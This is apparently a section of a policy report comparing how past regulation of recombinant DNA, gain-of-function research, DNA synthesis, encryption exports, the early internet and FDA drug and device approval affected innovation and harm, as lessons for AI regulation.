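Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Typically, a researcher cuts open a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, inserts a gene from another species, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. In the early 1970s, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, his colleague Robert Pollack objected because he worried that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in both laboratories and human intestines. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he stopped the work.

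In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause.

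About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause on some genetic engineering experiments. The final statement of the Asilomar Conference let most work resume under four levels of precaution. The lowest required lab coats and banned eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and waste treatment. The statement still ruled out some experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs and any that used more than ten litres of culture to make potentially harmful products. The participants wanted the standards to be strictest at the start, and recognised that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

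### From strict guidelines to exemptions

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued its guidelines in June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines assigned each permitted experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
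|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than outside, so that air flows inward |
| P4 | Isolated rooms and airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves |

Experiments with *E. coli* also received a level of biological containment. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain that rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmids so that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to prove this. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists only three EK2 combinations approved by January 1977, when nobody had yet submitted one for EK3. NIH also deferred six classes of experiment, including any release of an altered organism into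 the environment.

At first the guidelines bound only researchers funded by the NIH, and later they also bound those funded by other federal agencies. Companies didn't have to follow them, but most chose to. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Two states and several towns did make the guidelines compulsory, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to say that state and local proposals failed too. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council suspended P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT for six months while a review board studied the matter. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than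 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra restrictions.

The relaxation started with evidence about K-12. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that the strain was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH also paid for direct tests of the danger. In the best-known test, scientists put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Almost none of the mice became infected.

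NIH lowered most containment levels in December 1978 and added a procedure for further changes. In 1980 it let many researchers notify a local committee instead of NIH, and in July 1981 it exempted most work with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed in 1981 making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

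Talbot reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of these altered organisms and nobody had shown any actual hazard. People didn't start falling ill once NIH exempted most of the work from the containment rules, as we would expect if the rules had been preventing illness. So the risk was probably low from the start, and the strictest rules for ordinary experiments probably prevented very little.

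The rules made some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a P4 laboratory at a British military site, and the results showed that its material was contaminated with rat DNA. Genentech, a Californian company, succeeded first that year with a synthetic gene, which faced lighter restrictions. The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, only six years after the first guidelines, so the delay to the industry's first major product cannot have been very long.

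Both sides of the AI debate can therefore cite this case. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) presents it as self-regulation that was targeted enough to let a new technology flourish. Supporters of precaution can reply that the scientists stopped their work before asking for evidence. Berg later thought that this early caution helped the technology succeed by calming the public. That is plausible, but no country offers a clean test of it, and Cambridge suspended the research even after the federal guidelines were out.

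The procedure is the part most worth copying. It set a ten-litre limit and lowered containment levels as evidence came in, which is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. It worked partly because one agency paid for nearly all the research, and because scientists could test for the feared harm in mice instead of waiting to see whether people fell ill.

### Dangerous germs and mail-order DNA

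Controls on research that makes dangerous germs more dangerous have instead become tighter. There is evidence of real accidents. SARS escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004, and an influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that it probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers paused such work for a year, and from 2014 to 2017 the American government stopped funding it for several viruses.

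The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research at home and abroad. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that bring research under the ban if the research could also seriously harm society. They include making a germ spread more easily, defeating a vaccine, recreating an extinct virus, and making a germ resistant to useful drugs. The last was also on Berg's list in 1974. Earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens, so a scientist could avoid the rules by working with an unlisted one. If an experiment only might lead to one of the seven outcomes, the institution must weigh the experiment's risks and benefits and send it for federal review.

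The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban's categories are so broad that it will hinder the response to outbreaks. If the society is right, that is a serious drawback, since the same experiments can help people prepare vaccines. The ban is planned to start in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, projects already flagged as dangerous stay on hold until the agency sets its own detailed requirements. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, though officials have said they will explore ways to include it.

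The 1976 guidelines, much amended, are still in force, but NIH (2026) published a draft replacement in August and took comments until 19 October. The draft would cover natural germs and toxins as well as altered organisms, and would cut paperwork for low-risk work. It would apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever pays for the project. Including natural germs makes sense, because whether an organism has been genetically engineered turned out to be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Natural smallpox virus is far more dangerous than E. coli K-12 with a frog gene.

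Companies now sell DNA made to order, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how private organisations responded in the mid-2000s with software that companies could use voluntarily to screen orders. Voluntary screening has had large gaps. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

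On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, verify the customer and report suspicious orders. Laboratory machines that print DNA must block any job that an approved screening system has not cleared. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

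A privately funded buyer can still go to a supplier that doesn't screen. The 1976 guidelines had the same gap, but it matters more here because the people to worry about are not applying for federal grants. Many companies want a law that covers everybody, since those that screen compete with those that save money by not screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts industry support among the reasons for the political momentum, but warns that companies could also shape the rules in their own favour. In June, scientists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter, which GEN published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federal grantees, but neither had passed by mid-November.

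### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States put encryption on its list of munitions, along with tanks and missiles. Americans could make and use any encryption at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the applications.

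From 1992 officials readily approved mass-market software for export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. The browser company Netscape sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. Breaking a 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as much work as breaking a 40-bit one. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days using spare time on other people's computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

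The controls also led to some absurd distinctions. In 1994 officials let an engineer export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing the source code printed in the book. Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the whole program as a set of books, shipped them legally to Europe and scanned them back into a computer.

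In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of every key for use with legal authorisation. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access, and few people bought the chip. In 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that the spread of unbreakable encryption would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism. One House committee approved a bill to require police access to encryption sold within the United States, but Congress never passed it.

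The government loosened its export controls in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient one and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop ways for the police to recover keys. In January 2000 the administration let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. It also let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government.

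Officials had concluded that the controls on encryption no longer worked, rather than that encryption was harmless, as NIH had concluded about K-12. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. That year, a federal appeals court ruled that the restrictions on source code violated free speech, though it later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors and that the controls did not improve security.

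### What happened to the predicted harms

For the first twelve years, the FBI's prediction looked badly wrong. American courts began collecting figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, and until 2012 no police force reported that encryption had defeated a wiretap. The violent crime rate fell by more than a third between 1997 and 2019, although there were many reasons for that.

Then messaging apps and phones began to encrypt by default. In 2019 police met encryption in more than 400 of about 3,200 wiretaps and could not read most of them. These figures understate the problem, because police rarely seek a wiretap on a service they know they can't read. But the FBI overstated the problem in 2017, when it said it could not open nearly 7,800 phones and other devices. It later admitted that it had counted many of them more than once, and the *Washington Post* reported that the true figure was between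 1,000 and 2,000.

Police have found other ways to investigate people who use encryption. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. Phones also produce location records and lists of contacts that detectives did not have in 1997.

Child abuse may be the worst harm linked to encryption. Meta made encryption the default on Facebook Messenger in December 2023, and in 2024 it reported several million fewer incidents of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports. Meta could probably see less of the abuse, since there is no reason to think that so much of it stopped. Ransomware gangs also use strong encryption to lock victims' files, and took in more than $1 billion in 2023. Export controls would hardly have stopped them, because the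 encryption methods have been in textbooks for decades.

The controls also did damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers into using the weak keys that companies had made for export in the 1990s, because roughly a third of secure websites still accepted them. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into the networks of American telephone companies, including the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps, and federal officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. Freeh was right that encryption would hinder the police, but he greatly exaggerated how much and gave too little weight to the crimes it prevents.

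### Opening the internet to business

The internet was also restricted at first. Thierer points out that commercial use was forbidden until 1989, and quotes a 1982 MIT handbook that told students it was illegal to use the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, for anything that did not directly support government business. He argues that the ban had an enormous opportunity cost, because email, web browsers and online shopping took off once it ended.

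That account needs some corrections. The ban was a condition of using a taxpayer-funded network, and private services such as CompuServe sold email and online forums on their own networks throughout the 1980s. Researchers were sending email on the ARPANET in the early 1970s. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, a public physics laboratory in Geneva, and students and staff at a publicly funded centre in Illinois wrote the first popular browser. The ban probably delayed the spread of these technologies more than their invention.

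Restrictions on commercial use of the internet also ended gradually. Vint Cerf, the internet pioneer whom Thierer quotes in praise of permissionless innovation, had to ask federal officials for permission to connect a commercial email service in 1989. The National Science Foundation limited commercial traffic on its network, the main American backbone, until Congress loosened the limits in 1992. It shut the network down in 1995 and left private companies to carry the traffic.

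Section 230, the liability shield of 1996, came out of two court cases. In 1991 a judge found that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because it had not reviewed the contents. In 1995 another judge held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's post because it tried to moderate its forums. A company that tried to moderate was therefore worse off than one that did nothing. Congress responded by protecting platforms whether they moderate or not. The shield has never covered federal crimes, copyright or a platform's own statements, and since 2018 it has had an exception for sex trafficking.

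In 1997 an appeals court read the new law broadly, holding that America Online was not liable for false posts about a man even if it had left them up after he complained. In Shavell's terms, the ruling cuts the chance of a successful lawsuit to almost nothing, and with it the platform's financial reason to take care. In Europe, a 2000 law protects websites from liability only if they remove illegal material once they know about it.

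The Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* followed in July 1997. It called for the private sector to lead, and for governments to avoid unnecessary restrictions and keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. It had no legal force. It also supported encryption with recoverable keys, so the administration was less relaxed about security than about trade.

Ordinary laws on fraud, contracts and monopolies always applied to the internet, and in 1998 Congress also restricted the collection of data from children under 13. Thierer concedes in an essay for the magazine Discourse (2021) that the United States abolished no major technology regulator or law during these 25 years, and that most of the agencies grew.

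### Gains and harms

In that essay, Thierer measures success by American dominance. Half of the 356 private start-ups worth at least $1 billion in mid-2019 were American, and so were 15 of the 25 companies on a 2018 list of the world's most innovative. The list partly measures research spending and revenue, so it favours big companies. Ordinary users have also gained a lot that these figures don't count, such as free search, maps and video calls.

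Critics attribute different results to the same policy. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) blame the failure to regulate large technology companies for concentrated markets, secrecy and widespread corporate surveillance. They argue that AI is making these problems worse, because developers train models on data from those markets and sell the models through the same search engines and app stores. They do not compare countries with different rules, so their essay cannot show how much of the harm a stricter policy would have prevented.

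**Privacy** has the clearest link to policy, because the United States still has no general federal privacy law. Facebook let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and it estimated that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica may have obtained data on up to 87 million people. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion, which was less than a month of its revenue.

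Online fraud has grown quickly. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, a third more than the year before. Fraud was already illegal, and many of the criminals are abroad, so the light rules of the 1990s explain only part of it. But platforms may have too little reason to keep fraudsters out. Reuters reported in 2025, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive.

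The evidence on young people is mixed. In 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used Facebook's arrival at different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006 as a natural experiment. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, by about a fifth as much as it typically does when someone loses a job. But those students were adults using a much simpler website than today's platforms. A committee of the National Academies concluded in 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to keep out children under 16, which should eventually produce better evidence.

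A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, where it handled about 90 percent of American queries. Another judge rejected a similar case against Meta in 2025, finding that it faced real competition from TikTok and YouTube. Google's share of searches is just as high in Europe, which has much stricter privacy law, so American policy alone is unlikely to explain the concentration.

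### How much was policy?

Defenders of the American approach rely most on the comparison with Europe. Thierer writes that layers of "permission slips" kept social media and the sharing economy from developing in other countries. But the European law that limited websites' liability in 2000 also forbade member states from requiring prior approval for online services. Europe did have stricter data protection from 1995, and its platforms had a weaker liability shield, but a new website needed no prior approval in Paris, just as in California.

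The United States had other advantages. The government had paid for much of the early research. In 1979 it told pension funds that they could invest in venture capital, which gave American start-ups far more money than European ones could raise. American start-ups also had a huge home market with one language. Even regulation helped. The Federal Communications Commission made telephone companies let customers plug in their own equipment, which later included modems, and exempted online services from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid. Americans could often stay online all evening for the price of a local call, while many Europeans paid by the minute.

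China complicates the case for permissionless innovation. Since 2000 it has required commercial websites to get a licence, and it censors them heavily, yet it has produced Alibaba, Tencent and the owner of TikTok. These companies had an enormous home market, and the government blocked many of their foreign rivals. Officials also left their business methods fairly free for years. China therefore shows that a country can build giant internet companies without making permissionless innovation its official policy, but not that strict rules are harmless.

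Narrower studies give better evidence that the rules mattered. In 2008 an American court decided that a cable company could store programmes for its customers on remote servers without infringing copyright, which reduced the legal risk for cloud computing. In research funded by a technology industry association, the economist Josh Lerner compared investment in the United States and Europe before and after the decision. He estimated that the ruling brought American cloud companies an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion of venture capital over two and a half years. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's stricter privacy law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps probably had little value, and the study does not put a value on the privacy that users gained. Both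 results support the claim that lighter rules bring more investment and more new products, but the effects are much too small to explain the whole gap between the American and European technology industries.

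## Measured effects of stricter and looser drug and device rules

Governments have both tightened and loosened the rules for medicines and medical devices, and regulators keep better records of these products than anyone keeps of websites. Economists can therefore estimate how much approval costs and how much harm it prevents, although their estimates of the costs are better.

### New drugs after 1962

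Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known early attempt to measure the downsides of the 1962 law. In a 1973 paper, he counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. According to the economics website Econlib, companies introduced an average of 43 a year in the decade before the law and 16 a year in the decade after. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman built a model in which the supply of new drugs follows demand after a delay. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and ran it forward. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) reports that the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

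He also estimated the law's financial effect on consumers, which Seidman summarises in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*. Consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because established drugs faced less competition.

The main weakness of Peltzman's method is that his model includes only demand. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several factors it omits: chemists may have used up the easier discoveries, thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious, and better science made testing more thorough and more expensive. Peltzman's method attributes the effects of all these factors to the law. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing in 1973 that companies would have tried fewer risky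 drugs after thalidomide even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

The FDA objected at the same hearings that the decline had begun before 1962. Peltzman knew this and answered that the relationship between demand and new drugs changed when the law came in. This answers the objection only in part, because if researchers had started to run out of ideas in about 1960, most of the resulting shortfall would have come after 1962 and appeared in his model as an effect of the law.

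The FDA also argued that only unimportant drugs had disappeared and that the number of important ones had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant fall. Sales figures support him. Grabowski and colleagues count 233 new chemical entities in 1957–61 and 76 in 1967–71, while new drugs' share of all prescription drug sales fell from 20 percent to 5.5 percent. If doctors hadn't wanted the missing drugs, the share should have fallen much less than the number of new drugs.

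Doctors may want drugs that don't work. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the hearings, pointed to an often-prescribed drug that most experts thought hardly anyone should take. But Peltzman also checked the ratings of three groups of medical experts, who judged fewer than 10 percent of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962. The 30 percent that failed the official review of older drugs were a share of all products, including new combinations of old ingredients. So the law probably removed many useless products, but this explains little of the fall in new chemical entities.

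### Britain and the drug lag

A country with looser rules is a better comparison than a forecast. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, the pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna used Britain as that comparison. A committee there had reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1963, but the law did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They traced 180 drugs in nine areas of medicine up to the end of 1971.

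| Where the drug was on sale | Number of drugs | Average time ahead of the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Britain only | 77 | 3.3 years so far |
| United States only | 21 | 3.2 years so far |
| Both, Britain first | 43 | 2.8 years |
| Both, United States first | 25 | 2.4 years |
| Both, in the same year | 14 | None |

Critics of the FDA called this the "drug lag". The United States was the fifty-sixth country to get cromolyn sodium, which prevents asthma attacks. Wardell and Lasagna estimated that at least 3,700 Americans died of accidental poisoning by sedatives during five years in which Britain had approved a much safer kind of sleeping pill and the United States had not. They judged that earlier approval and promotion could have prevented a third of those deaths, based on how popular the safer pills were in New Zealand. This estimate assumes the safer pills would have replaced the dangerous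 ones in the homes where people died.

They also found little harm from the extra drugs available in Britain, and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained. But they wrote too early to count all the harm. When Nelson challenged Peltzman to name a valuable drug that Americans were missing, Peltzman named two, including the heart drug practolol. Practolol turned out to damage the eyes and bowels of hundreds of British patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

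A count of drugs also can't show how much healthier the British were as a result, or that the 1962 law caused the lag. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who thought there were already enough drugs on the market, had been able to block new heart drugs, and that the agency approved none between 1968 and 1972. Its managers then began to clear such bottlenecks, while Britain tightened its own rules. Wardell and Lasagna found that by mid-1974 Britain had lost its lead in antibacterial drugs but not in heart drugs. At least part of the lag therefore came from how the agency ran its reviews, and it could shrink without a change in the law.

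Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to estimate how much harder drug discovery was getting everywhere. They divided the number of new drugs discovered in each country by its companies' research spending. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, this ratio fell to about a sixth of its former level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If everything except American regulation affected both countries equally, regulation roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug. In their full analysis, they estimated that regulation multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which was somewhat more than a third of the total rise.

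The estimate by Grabowski and colleagues is the most convincing of the early ones because it allows for the rival explanations. It may be too low, since Britain also tightened its rules in 1963 and British companies had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. But the British figures cover only two years before the American law, 1960 and 1961, and if American companies happened to do unusually well in those years, the estimate is too high.

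### Faster reviews after 1992

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay the FDA for reviews and the agency accepts deadlines. The FDA had to complete 90 percent of its reviews within six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others. The law did not change the required evidence of safety and effectiveness, so its effects reflect faster reviews rather than lower standards.

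Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, studied 662 approvals. The average time from application to approval fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Approval times had already been falling by 1.7 percent a year before the user fee law, so they credited the law and its renewal with only about two-thirds of the drop. To get that share, they assumed the earlier trend would have continued at the same pace.

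*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that the extra speed saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also estimates that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

Philipson and colleagues calculated the gain in life-years by estimating an economic benefit of $18 billion to $31 billion and converting it at an implied $100,000 per life-year. They did not count patients who lived longer. Between $11 billion and $13 billion of the benefit was extra profit for drug companies. The consumers' share, $5 billion to $19 billion, converts to 50,000 to 190,000 life-years. The low end of that range is below the upper bound on the harm. Profits matter because they pay for future research, but the gain and the harm are closer than they appear from the headline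 figures.

The estimate of harm has a worse problem, because Philipson and colleagues relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies had chosen to send to the FDA, and most harm never appears in such reports. The 2008 version of their study counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004 and withdrew because it increased the risk of heart attacks. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared Californian patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, and estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationally. A 2024 reassessment used that estimate in the calculation. If 44 percent of the heart attacks were fatal, Vioxx alone caused the loss of between 627,000 and 998,000 life-years, at least twice the highest estimate of the law's benefit.

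Graham's figures also come from a model, and a senior FDA official dismissed them for that reason. It is also unclear whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx. Merck applied in November 1998 and got approval six months later. In March 2000 a large trial showed more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than on an older painkiller. If the FDA had reviewed Vioxx at its average 1991 speed, it would have had that result before deciding. But the agency let Merck keep selling the drug for about four years after seeing the result, so it might have approved Vioxx anyway. The law could deserve almost none of the blame or most of it, and whether the calculation shows a net benefit or a net harm depends on how much it deserves.

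The FDA's deadlines provide further evidence that haste does harm. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. These drugs were two to three times as likely to leave the market later for safety reasons as those approved in the months after the deadline, the Harvard Gazette reports. The FDA disputed this. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among the drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The researchers rechecked their data and stood by the finding. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) later found the same pattern using safety warnings and alerts as well as withdrawals.

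Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change these results a lot, and nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. The comparison is still fairly good because both groups of drugs had taken about the same time to review. It suggests that the danger comes less from speed itself than from a fixed deadline that pushes officials to settle their remaining doubts too quickly.

Mulligan (2022), in *Peltzman Revisited*, adds two recent cases in favour of speed. After Congress renewed the fees for generic drugs in 2017 and the barriers to producing them came down, more manufacturers entered the market and prices dropped. The accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 brought what Mulligan calls unprecedented net benefits. Mulligan also points out that delay has risks, because people waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unproven ones that the FDA doesn't control. The evidence on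 generics rests partly on the order of events, so other changes at the time may explain some of the effect. The vaccines show how valuable it can be to save months in an emergency, but not that one can skip the proof, because their makers tested them in randomised trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

### A natural experiment with medical devices

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, has the best evidence on what happens when a regulator loosens its requirements. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. For Class III, the strictest, a maker generally needs clinical evidence and full approval, at an average cost of $75 million. For Class II, it usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million and takes ten months. Both cost figures come from a survey of mostly young companies. For Class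 I, the maker generally only has to register its factory.

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared the devices that moved with similar ones that didn't. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II on the agency's own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines. A much larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I.

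The timing of the changes had little to do with new inventions. The FDA took about ten years to announce the change for contact lenses because the data it needed belonged to the manufacturers. It chose many of the Class II devices after Congress ordered a review, using an undisclosed cutoff for past accidents. Before the changes, the devices that switched class and those that didn't had followed similar trends.

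Rogers used three control groups, since each could mislead in its own way:

- for each device that moved, two that never did and had similar numbers of patents or accidents in the previous five years
- devices that treat similar ailments and carry similar risks
- devices that the FDA moved only after the period of the study

The results below use the first group, which Rogers prefers, and are yearly figures for the average device type. "Uncertain" means that a change is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

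| | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

Patents more than doubled after a move from Class III to Class II, and comparisons with the other two control groups show even bigger increases. The new patents were also worth about twice as much, judging by how share prices moved when the patent office granted them. Companies submitted about four new devices a year, up from one. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600 percent, from roughly one every fourteen years to one every two years. This increase implies that approval deterred more companies than it attracted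 here, although some of its defenders argue that it attracts companies because buyers trust approved products.

Moving a device from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, but it made treatment cheaper. Rogers reports that prices of outpatient procedures using these devices fell by 32 percent, which is a difference in logarithms and equals an ordinary fall of about 27 percent. The estimate also depends on how one links procedures to devices. Rogers used a language model to link them, but with links made by professional medical coders, the fall is about 13 percent. Prices hardly changed for the devices that moved from Class III to Class II.

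### Did the devices become less safe?

For each type of device that left Class III, reported hospitalisations rose from about one every four years to about three a year, and the rise is statistically significant in the preferred comparison. Comparisons with the other control groups show a rise of nearly the same size but are too noisy to rule out chance. Rogers's conclusion that severe accidents did not increase is therefore too confident for these devices. More patients were probably using them, so the risk to each patient may not have changed, but Rogers could link only three of the twelve types to insurance records, which is too few to check this.

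Reports of harm rose much less among the devices that moved to Class I than among the control devices. The estimate of 1.8 fewer hospitalisations a year for each type of device reflects this difference, since a type with only 0.14 hospitalisations a year can't have 1.8 fewer. Rogers calculates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would have been without the move.

The health economist Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution thinks a change in record-keeping may explain some of this. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, he points out that the FDA's database grew in stages, adding reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened around then. When few reports reached the database, two devices with quite different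 risks could look alike until manufacturers began to report, so parallel trends in the earlier years would prove very little.

In the December 2025 version, Rogers divided the number of serious accidents by the number of procedures for 15 types of device, and the rate still fell. This accounts for changes in how much doctors used the devices, but not for changes in who sent reports. The share of all reports that involve serious harm accounts for reporting changes better, though Rogers uses it mainly to compare older and newer devices. Fiedler's preferred remedies, such as using only the kinds of report that the database always covered, would be more convincing.

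### Liability in place of approval

Rogers argues that devices became safer after the regulator stopped reviewing them because their makers lost the protection from lawsuits that approval had given them. In the 1990s, many makers of Class II devices could defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's rules, but makers of Class I devices could not. Moving a device to Class I therefore removed the review and increased the company's expected liability for injuries. A move from Class III to Class II left the defence in place, which would explain why safety didn't improve there.

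Two pieces of evidence support this. First, Shavell's model predicts that liability works best on companies with enough assets to pay, and the improvement was concentrated among large companies, which became more than 150 percent more likely to file a patent that mentioned safety features. Small companies changed less, and after the move more of the injury claims against them ended in bankruptcy. Second, in 2015 the FDA deregulated some devices whose makers already had no special protection, and safety did not detectably change.

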